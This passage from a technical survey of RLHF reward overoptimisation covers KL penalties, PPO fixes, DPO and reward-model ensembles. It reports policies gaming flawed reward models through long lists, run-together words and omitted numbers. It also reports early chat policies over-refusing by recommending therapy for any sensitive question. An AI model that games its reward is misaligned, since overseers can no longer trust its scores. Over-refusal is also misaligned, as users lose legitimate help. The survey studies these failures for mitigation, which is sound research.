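The proof starts from a simplified case where each response has an independent, normally distributed reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows only as √(log 2M). A separate argument limits the gain to a multiple of √K, regardless of the data.

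They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, √M explained 80% and M itself 57%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell the two apart, although √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises it by only 40%. The KL budget should grow with log M, by about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the data.

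Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, but the assumption of independent rewards leaves this out. Aouad and colleagues also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

In one set of PPO runs, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty. At a given KL, a penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score.

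The theory predicts the first half of this result. Among all policies with the same KL, the exact optimum π⋆ has the highest average proxy reward. The penalty therefore pushes PPO toward the changes that raise proxy reward most per unit of KL. The objective does not include gold reward, and in these runs all of the extra proxy reward was error.

The KL penalty acts like early stopping. Without a penalty, the policy's gold score rises to a peak and then falls as training continues. With a penalty, the policy follows the same curve but stops where further proxy reward no longer outweighs the penalty for additional KL. Choosing the penalty weight therefore amounts to choosing a point on the curve, and an engineer could have obtained the same gold score by saving copies of the unpenalised policy during training and picking the right one. Either method needs gold scores or, in practice, human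 judgements to find the peak.

A KL penalty still matters if nobody stops the run in time. Gao and colleagues also report evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO's built-in constraint on each update also slowed the growth of the KL, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they do not know why.

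The weight of the KL penalty varied widely between teams, and Bai and colleagues used only 0.001. Their KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected they might not need the penalty at all.

The gold model also limits what the experiment can show. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between labels and what people want, such as when labellers choose a response that only looks correct. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may make correlated errors, so results with a gold model may not carry over to people. If a proxy shares the gold model's errors, the gold score will not fall when the policy exploits them, and the experiment will underestimate the damage. Their main results come from one set of prompts,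 although they saw visually similar curves in a question-answering setting. They expect that the laws could fail for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, which their policies could not do.

### How one overrated response takes over

Ordinary noise in the reward model does not explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that a response's expected true reward still rises with its proxy score, only more slowly. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, a response that scores 4 points above average is really 2 points above average. Selecting harder wastes half the effort on noise, but it never makes things worse. (This reassurance depends on extreme errors being very rare, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows what can happen when they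 are not.)

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, however long they get. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the labellers saw.

A case with three responses is small enough to solve exactly. Call them dull, good and bad. The reward model is right about the first two and badly overrates the third:

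| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.01 | −1 | 4 |

Let β again be the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by e^(proxy reward / β) gives 0.69, 0.82 and 0.55, so the bad response already has a probability of 27% under the exact optimum.

| Policy | Probability of the bad response | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
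|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| β = 2 | 6% | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| β = 1 | 27% | 0.74 | 1.46 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 91% | 3.94 | 3.71 | −0.84 |

The proxy reward rises at every step. The true reward rises slightly, because the good response also becomes more common, and then falls well below its starting value. A single reward-model error on a rare response is enough to cause this fall. If the reward model had given the bad response its correct score of −1, the true reward at the optimum for β = 0.5 would have been 0.76.

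The final KL of 3.94 nats is much less than the 14 to 18 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' successful policies. How much KL is safe depends on which reward-model errors the policy can reach.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. This reward model correctly orders 95% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, because the bad response seldom appears. When such pairs are drawn from the policy trained with β = 0.5, the same reward model correctly orders less than 2% of them, because nearly every pair contains the bad response. This is an extreme version of the anti-correlation that Stiennon and colleagues observed.

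### The feedback loop

Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. The policy writes these responses more often, so their errors count for more in every later average. Underrating a rare response does little harm, because the policy then writes it even less often.

Those overestimates are likely to occur where the reward model had few training examples. As the policy improves its score, it moves towards responses that score higher than almost anything in the comparison data. The reward model has not been trained to distinguish excellent responses in this range from ones that merely share their features. Its errors grow, and each update moves the policy further towards responses whose scores are raised by those errors. With a fixed dataset, no new labels correct them. Liu and colleagues compare this to adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst uses earlier results from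 a dataset to decide what to test next on the same data. The original error estimates then no longer apply.

Some of the early policies that Bai and colleagues trained for a chat assistant over-optimised for harmlessness and answered every remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. The data collection made this worse because labellers had picked the *more* harmful of two responses. The reward model had therefore learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and the policy could easily learn to score very well by flatly refusing.

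They also devised a test that needs no further human labels. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against only one of them. Early in training, both models gave similar scores. Later, the other model gave lower scores than the one used for training, which suggests that the policies were exploiting errors specific to that one. With smaller reward models, the gap appeared at lower scores. But the test misses any error that both models share, and models trained on two halves of one dataset probably share many.

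Their remedy was to retrain the reward model with fresh comparisons from the latest policy, much as Ziegler and colleagues had done in 2019. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

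R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k stages, new labels therefore add βd log k to the gold score. This is 1.39βd for four stages and 2.08βd for eight, and each doubling adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that distances add up from one stage to the next, and it must fail when the stages become very short, because the formula is wrong near d = 0. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate.

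## 2023 to 2024: repairing PPO or doing without it

By 2023, researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to reproduce RLHF with open models, and their PPO runs often failed. Some groups repaired PPO piece by piece, while others removed most of it or gave up reinforcement learning.

### Why PPO was fragile

PPO for language models keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the total at nearly four times the policy's size. Four models of 7 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, take 56 gigabytes. Training needs much more, because a common setup uses 16 bytes per trained parameter, including gradients and optimiser state. Training the policy and the value network brings the total to about 250 gigabytes, more than three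 80-gigabyte processors can hold.

The reward model gives one score, at the end of the response. Every other token receives only its share of the KL penalty, so PPO has to work out which tokens deserve credit for the score. It relies on the value network's prediction V(sₜ) of the reward still to come after the text so far, sₜ:

δₜ = Rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at token t, and δₜ measures how much better things went at that token than the value network predicted. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the actual reward from token t onward minus V(sₜ). A smaller λ reduces noise but relies more on the predictions. At the common setting of 0.95, the final score has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. The advantages of early tokens in a long answer therefore depend almost entirely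 on the value network's predictions.

The value network starts out unreliable because developers usually copy it from the reward model, whose training affects only the output at the last token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows a response for which the reward model outputs 0.65 at the final token but as low as −7.04 at earlier tokens. The value network also has to predict the rewards of the current policy, which changes with every update.

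Published papers left out many of the coding choices that made PPO work. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 when they rebuilt the summarisation system of Stiennon and colleagues.

### Warning signs and PPO-max

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) looked for measurements that distinguish good PPO runs from bad ones. Most of their tests used a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model. With plain PPO, the training loss converged and the reward model's scores rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that scored well. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse", but it is a case of overoptimisation because the training ran smoothly.

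Three other measurements did change as the policy went wrong. Its responses grew longer, its KL from the supervised model rose, and its perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A falling value means the policy is repeating itself with growing confidence. None of these measurements requires a human judge. However, length and perplexity also shifted early in training under every variant the team tried, so an early change does not identify a bad run. The measurements also could not rank two models of similar quality.

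The reward model's accuracy was also not enough to predict how well PPO would work. The model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version.

They then tested individual changes to PPO. One was to normalise and clip the reward:

r̃ = clip((r − mean) / sd, −δ, δ)

where the mean and standard deviation (sd) come from earlier scores, and δ is now the clipping limit. Normalising corrects for a score scale that drifts during training. Clipping limits the damage from extreme scores, which may be reward-model errors. With δ = 0.3, a response 8 standard deviations above average earns no more than one 0.3 above it. But clipping also discards information: if scores follow a normal distribution, 76% of responses lie outside the limits and receive one of only two rewards.

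Clipping steadied training for a while, but even with δ = 0.3 the warning measurements kept rising, and Zheng and colleagues expected the same failure in a longer run. Clipping caps the reward but doesn't stop the policy from concentrating on the responses that reach the cap. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation without clipping made little difference.

Zheng and colleagues found that only a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness kept long runs stable. The bonus was very sensitive to its settings and had no clear advantage, so they recommended the penalty, with a weight of 0.05, fifty times what Bai and colleagues had used. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, because Zheng and colleagues compared runs of equal length rather than policies at equal KL.

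Together, clipping and the KL penalty also limit the KL of any policy that beats the reference on the full objective. With δ = 0.3 the rewards span at most 0.6, so with β = 0.05 the limit is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 nats. This limit holds only while the mean and standard deviation used for normalising stay fixed. In the original reward units, the penalty's weight is β times the standard deviation, so normalising weakens the penalty if the scores bunch together during training.

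The value network and the advantages need different remedies:

| Change | Error it addresses | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Whiten advantages (subtract the batch mean, divide by the standard deviation) | Updates whose size depends on the reward's scale in that batch | With tight clipping, Zheng and colleagues saw an effect similar to clipping rewards |
| Copy the value network from the reward model | Poor advantages in the first updates | Huang and colleagues recommend it; Zheng and colleagues reached similar results from the supervised model |
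| Train the value network alone before PPO begins | A policy that learns from a value network that has not yet learned its task | Zheng and colleagues found training more stable |

PPO-max, Zheng and colleagues' final recipe, normalises and clips rewards, then applies the KL penalty token by token. It copies the value network from the reward model and trains it before PPO starts. It also clips gradients and the value network's loss, keeps only a small store of past samples, and adds some ordinary text prediction to limit the loss of general ability.

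PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without the earlier failure. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, people preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons do not measure the benefit of PPO-max over a well-tuned ordinary PPO. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than final performance.

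### The details that papers left out

Huang and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate throughout. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

Several of their details prevent errors that would be hard to see in a training curve. For example, the team disabled dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, two passes over the same text give different probabilities, so PPO's ratio ρ is not 1 before the first update, and the estimated KL contains noise unrelated to drift.

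The reward model learns to score only the end-of-text token, so an unfinished response has no meaningful score. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed reward of −1. They also used separate tokens for the end of the text and for padding, the filler that makes all sequences in a batch equally long. Many programs use one token for both, so when they ignore padding during supervised training, they also ignore the end of the text, and the model never learns to stop.

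The score of −1 for unfinished summaries discourages them only if finished ones usually score higher. In two of the paper's examples, the largest reward model scored complete summaries from the 1-billion-parameter supervised model at −3.4 and −4.0. A policy whose finished summaries score that low would get a higher score by leaving them unfinished.

Whitening the rewards, an optional step that rescales them within each batch, made summaries shorter and less popular with GPT-3.5. At equal length, the summaries were about as good with or without it. The paper does not explain the shortening, but its code suggests a possible reason. With m for the mean reward per token and s for the standard deviation, the code turns each reward R into

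R/s − m · (1/s − 1)

Ignoring the KL penalty, a 40-token summary that scores 2 at its end has m = 0.05 and s = 0.31. The final score becomes 6.4, and the last term subtracts 0.11 from each token's reward, so ten extra tokens lower the total by 1.1. If padding doesn't raise the score, the term penalizes length.

Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs ended with KLs of about 50 and 85 nats. They had higher penalised rewards than the other runs, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". At β = 0.05 the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the reward model's scores more than offset them.

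PPO worked as intended in those runs, and the reward model was probably at fault. At that size, its choices matched GPT-3.5's in only about 40% of comparisons, versus 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. The seed still mattered, since the same code and settings produced usable policies in the other two runs.

### Scores that differ between tasks

Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, traced some failures to reward models that score one kind of task higher than another. Their reward model, for instance, scored programming answers in a very different range from answers to general questions. They suggest that a policy may then answer other questions in the style of its programming answers.

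Such offsets cancel in the exact optimum, but during training the value network has to learn each task's offset. Until it does, a mediocre answer to a type of prompt that tends to score highly can receive a large positive advantage.

Their Advantage Model learns how much better a response is than the expected response to its prompt. It has the usual ranking loss plus two terms that bound the scores. With a for the advantage score and a margin m of 2.5, the added loss is

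−log σ(m − a(y_w)) − log σ(m + a(y_l))

The first term discourages scores far above 2.5 for preferred responses, and the second discourages scores far below −2.5 for rejected ones. For a preferred response, the penalty is 0.08 at a score of 0, 0.69 at 2.5 and 2.58 at 5. On public data, the change barely affected ranking accuracy (69.4%, up from 69.3%) but cut the calibration error from 4.70 to 3.48, so score differences matched human preferences more closely.

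Selective Rehearsal addresses forgetting. The program groups training prompts by similarity, takes the highest-scoring responses of the initial policy from each group, and has the policy keep imitating them during PPO. Peng and colleagues tested both methods on a 176-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 comparing each trained policy with the supervised model. The "forget set" contains examples like those the supervised model had already learned:

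| Training | Main test: wins / losses | Forget set: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 12.7% / 12.6% | 16.9% / 29.3% |
| Advantage Model | 14.9% / 10.4% | 9.7% / 8.4% |
| Advantage Model and rehearsal | 15.8% / 9.8% | 10.3% / 8.0% |

The Advantage Model cut losses on the forget set by more than two-thirds, but it also cut wins and raised ties from 54% to 82%. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing answers on that set less. Rehearsal added less than one percentage point to either win rate. With about 2,600 main-test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.7 points, so that gain could be due to chance. The runs lasted only 100 steps, too few to show whether the methods prevent failure later.

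### Dropping the value network

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that most of PPO is unnecessary for language models. PPO's safeguards come from settings where a policy starts with random parameters and a large update can destroy what it has learned. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients should be much less erratic.

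They tested this on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Training reward was highest at λ = 1, where the value network serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference, and when clipping was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

Their alternative treats the whole response as a single action and uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from 1992. For the baseline they used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples k responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others:

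Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

If four responses earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. A response does not contribute to its own baseline, so the expected gradient is unchanged. Subtracting the average of all four rewards, as GRPO does before any division by the standard deviation, gives −2, −1, 0 and 3. These are the first advantages multiplied by (k − 1)/k, which is 3/4 here, so a larger step size would remove the difference.

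RLOO needs three networks instead of PPO's four but must generate more responses per prompt. It keeps the KL penalty in the reward, using the log-ratio of the whole response. Ahmadian and colleagues report that plain REINFORCE beat PPO's win rates by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points across their models and datasets, and that RLOO also outperformed PPO.

The argument depends on samples from a recent policy. The low clipping rate shows that the policy changed little between generating a batch and learning from it, which may not hold for systems that keep generating text with old checkpoints. RLOO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a single bad sentence lowers the probability of the good ones around it. It corrects errors in the optimiser but not in the reward model, so the better optimiser can find overrated responses sooner.

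### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z. Because nobody can compute Z, Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

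Any policy is thus the exact optimum for some reward, and this formula recovers that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π⋆(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π⋆(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))

Replacing π⋆ with the policy in training and putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

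loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))

A trainer needs only four log-probabilities per comparison: two responses under two models. There is no separate reward model, no value network and no sampling during training, so there is no sampled KL either. β log(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the weight

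σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w)

which is 0.5 at the start and larger when the policy has the order wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, they found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and dialogue.

DPO's implicit reward is harder to adjust than an ordinary reward model's score. A reward model can raise a score by 3 points by adjusting its last layer. With β = 0.05, DPO requires a log-ratio difference of 3 / 0.05 = 60 nats for the same gap, or about 1 nat per token across two 30-token summaries. Huang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model at all three model sizes and with all four seeds.

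### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The derivation of DPO assumes that the comparisons determine the reward of every response. A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the DPO loss does not directly constrain the rest.

For example, suppose the data cover only responses A and B, and the reference policy also sometimes writes C:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the reference (nats) |
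|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.79 |

Both trained policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. But the second policy's KL is more than five times the first's, and it nearly always writes C, which no labeller has judged. DPO avoids the errors of a sampled KL because it never measures the KL. Chi-squared preference optimisation, a later variant of DPO, adds a heavier penalty on large probability ratios.

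*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* proves a general version of this point and tests how much it matters. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses. The losses were DPO; IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards; and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

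Win rates for all three losses rose and then fell as the KL grew. With a small β, the models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and got worse from there. The 1-billion-parameter models declined almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' PPO formula, d(α − β log d), where d = √KL and β is a fitted constant, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates peak and then decline than that they follow this particular curve.

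Length was a likely cause of the decline, because DPO tends to exaggerate labellers' preference for longer answers. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction added to the loss. The correction changed the balance between KL and win rate, but the decline remained and may have become worse, which means the policy was exploiting something besides length.

The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit reward was less accurate than an ordinary reward model, but this therefore does not by itself show that a model trained with DPO will write worse summaries. The probability of the preferred responses also fell during training, but win rates improved at first as it fell, so it was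 not a reliable warning either.

### Putting the penalty inside the value function

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, applied similar algebra to single tokens and went back to sampling from the policy. Their method, KLQ, learns an action-value function Q(s, a), the penalised reward to expect after adding token a to text s. They write it in terms of the policy:

Q(s, a) = β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + V(s)

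where both probabilities are for the next token after s. KLQ trains Q to match estimates of the reward to come, using a squared error. Because Q contains the policy, every improvement to Q also updates the policy, without a separate policy loss or PPO's clipping.

The estimates use the expected value of Q at the next position, minus β times the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. Averaging the formula for Q over the policy's next token turns the log-ratio term into β times the same KL, so the two KL terms cancel and leave V. KLQ therefore accounts for the exact KL at each position without summing over the vocabulary or relying on the log-ratio of one sampled token, although it still has to sample the text that leads to each position.

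Brown and colleagues prove that an idealised version of KLQ makes the same updates as a modified PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping. When they trained 1-billion-parameter models, KLQ reached about the same reward and KL as PPO, with the same amount of computation per update. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, KLQ's responses won more often than PPO's at every penalty weight they tried, on both summaries and dialogue. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, and a 60% win rate from 32 independent judgements has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Judging each pair twice, in both orders, adds little independent evidence.

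Early tests by Brown and colleagues also suggested that relying on the value network's predictions helped KLQ, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found that it hurt PPO. Brown and colleagues sampled only one response per prompt, so they had no other responses to use as a baseline. They call the experiments preliminary, and they used default settings tuned for PPO.

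## 2023 to 2026: making the reward model harder to exploit

A more stable PPO or a simpler algorithm still optimises the same flawed reward, and the KL penalty doesn't correct it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only determined where a policy stopped on the curve of gold reward against KL. Developers have to change the training reward to get a higher gold reward at the same KL, and from 2023 researchers tested several ways of doing that.

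### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates should get ordinary scores from the others. An ensemble scores each response with k reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k:

Mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

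Worst case: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

Uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the k scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. For example, suppose four of five models overrate a bad response and the fifth does not, while all five agree on a sound one:

| Rule | Overrated response (4, 4, 4, 4, −1) | Sound response (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) |
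|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 |
| Worst case | −1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The mean still scores the bad response higher, while the other two rules score the good one higher. The worst-case rule has no setting to tune, but it also gives a good response a low score if just one ensemble member does.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed because human labellers often disagree.

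With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the reversed labels. These percentages depend on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point, so the shape of the curves is better evidence. The gold score never declined under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy.

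Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative ensemble rules reduced it but did not end it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 and ended with a clearly lower gold score.

Coste and colleagues measured the KL values in these PPO runs with k2. If a whole response has a log-ratio of 10, k2 gives 50. Applying k2 to each token reduces the error, but the values are still hard to compare with KLs from other papers.

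### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model and examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times, with different seeds, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

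The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Agreement fell further as a policy trained against one of the models. The training comparisons had determined how the models scored ordinary responses, but their scores on other responses were largely due to chance.

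The members of an ensemble must score responses on a common scale, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores. If one member adds 10 to all its scores for a prompt, the worst-case rule will rarely use them, because it takes the lowest score in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every member's scores towards the same centre.

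Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose summaries by best-of-n, then used a larger reward model to compare them with the supervised model's summaries. Summaries chosen by an ensemble whose members had different pretraining won 90% of the comparisons. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, like that of Coste and colleagues, won 87.3%, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. Taking the minimum score generally worked less well than the other rules Eisenstein and colleagues tried, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues.

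The ensembles also gave PPO a better trade-off between reward and KL, but some policies still overoptimised. A second evaluation used a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on the preference data. It showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensemble. This supports Gao and colleagues' concern about correlated errors.

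Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies wrote. They identified five exploits that survived even with the more diverse ensemble:

- About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers were.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a summary shared with its source, skipping gaps, also doubled.
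- When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague statement is harder to contradict.

Every member rewarded these habits, so an ensemble had no disagreement to penalise. Suppose three reward models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every 100 words. They give a 1,000-word answer 9, 10 and 11 points. The worst-case score is still 9, far above the roughly 2 points a good 200-word answer earns. The uncertainty-weighted score, with λ = 0.5, is 9.7. Ensembles can show when the choice between two ordinary responses is uncertain, but far from the training data the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

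### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with a distribution p, such as the spread of scores in an ensemble. Then they imagine an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution q, but who pays β for each nat of KL between q and p. The reward that remains is

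r̃ = minimum over q of (E_q[r] + β · KL(q, p)) = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low scores. The algebra is the same as for the exact RLHF optimum, with the sign of the reward reversed.

When β is large, r/β is small and we can expand the exponential:

r̃ ≈ mean − variance / (2β)

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. As β goes to infinity, the variance term vanishes, leaving the mean. As β goes to zero, the lowest score dominates the average of exp(−r/β), so r̃ approaches that score. For k members, r̃ exceeds the minimum by at most β · log k.

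The five scores from before (4, 4, 4, 4, −1) show the whole range:

| β | Exact r̃ | Mean − variance / (2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −37.00 |

The approximation fails badly for small β and can give a score of −37 to a response that no member scored below −1. Hahami and colleagues note this flaw but recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores. The variance estimate is also imprecise in small ensembles, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

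Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, which would leave no λ to tune. But for a KL weight of 0.01 the formula would give λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues report PPO runs with that weight and λ = 0.1. As Hahami and colleagues note, the derivation does not require the two values of β to be equal. If both are 0.05, the exact rule for five members lies within 0.08 of the minimum, so it is almost the worst-case rule. The paper contains no training runs, and its formula cannot correct shared errors because it accounts only for the uncertainty that p contains.

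The sign in the exponent determines whether uncertainty lowers or raises a response's reward. A Bayesian who averages exp(r/β) over the uncertainty, instead of assuming an adversary, gets +β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]. This is higher than the mean reward, so it would encourage the policy to exploit the uncertainty.

### Getting the benefit from one network

Five reward models take roughly five times the memory and computing time of one. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging specialised reward models, summarises two designs that need less of both. In one, the ensemble members share a network and differ only in the output layer. In the other, each member has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen network. The LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better. Neither design varies the pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the most useful source of diversity.

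In 2024, Ramé and colleagues introduced weight averaged reward models (WARM), a method that fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network and averages their parameters into a single model. This works because the fine-tuned models usually stay close enough for their average to perform well too. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained with a single reward model.

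If the members differ only in a linear output layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the mean of their scores. For whole networks this is only approximately true. WARM therefore approximates the mean rule while running only one model, but it can't penalise disagreement because it doesn't produce individual scores. It also requires members that share their pretraining.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduced AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. It uses the response's features, which are the vector in the model's last internal representation, and a matrix built from the features of the training comparisons. This can flag a response as unfamiliar even when the members of an ensemble would agree on its score. But a developer who downloads somebody else's reward model may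 not have the training comparisons needed to build the matrix.

InfoRM, by Miao and colleagues (2024), changes what the reward model can learn. The network first compresses a response into a noisy code z and computes the score from z alone. Training then balances two amounts of information:

information in z about the preference − γ · information in z about the response

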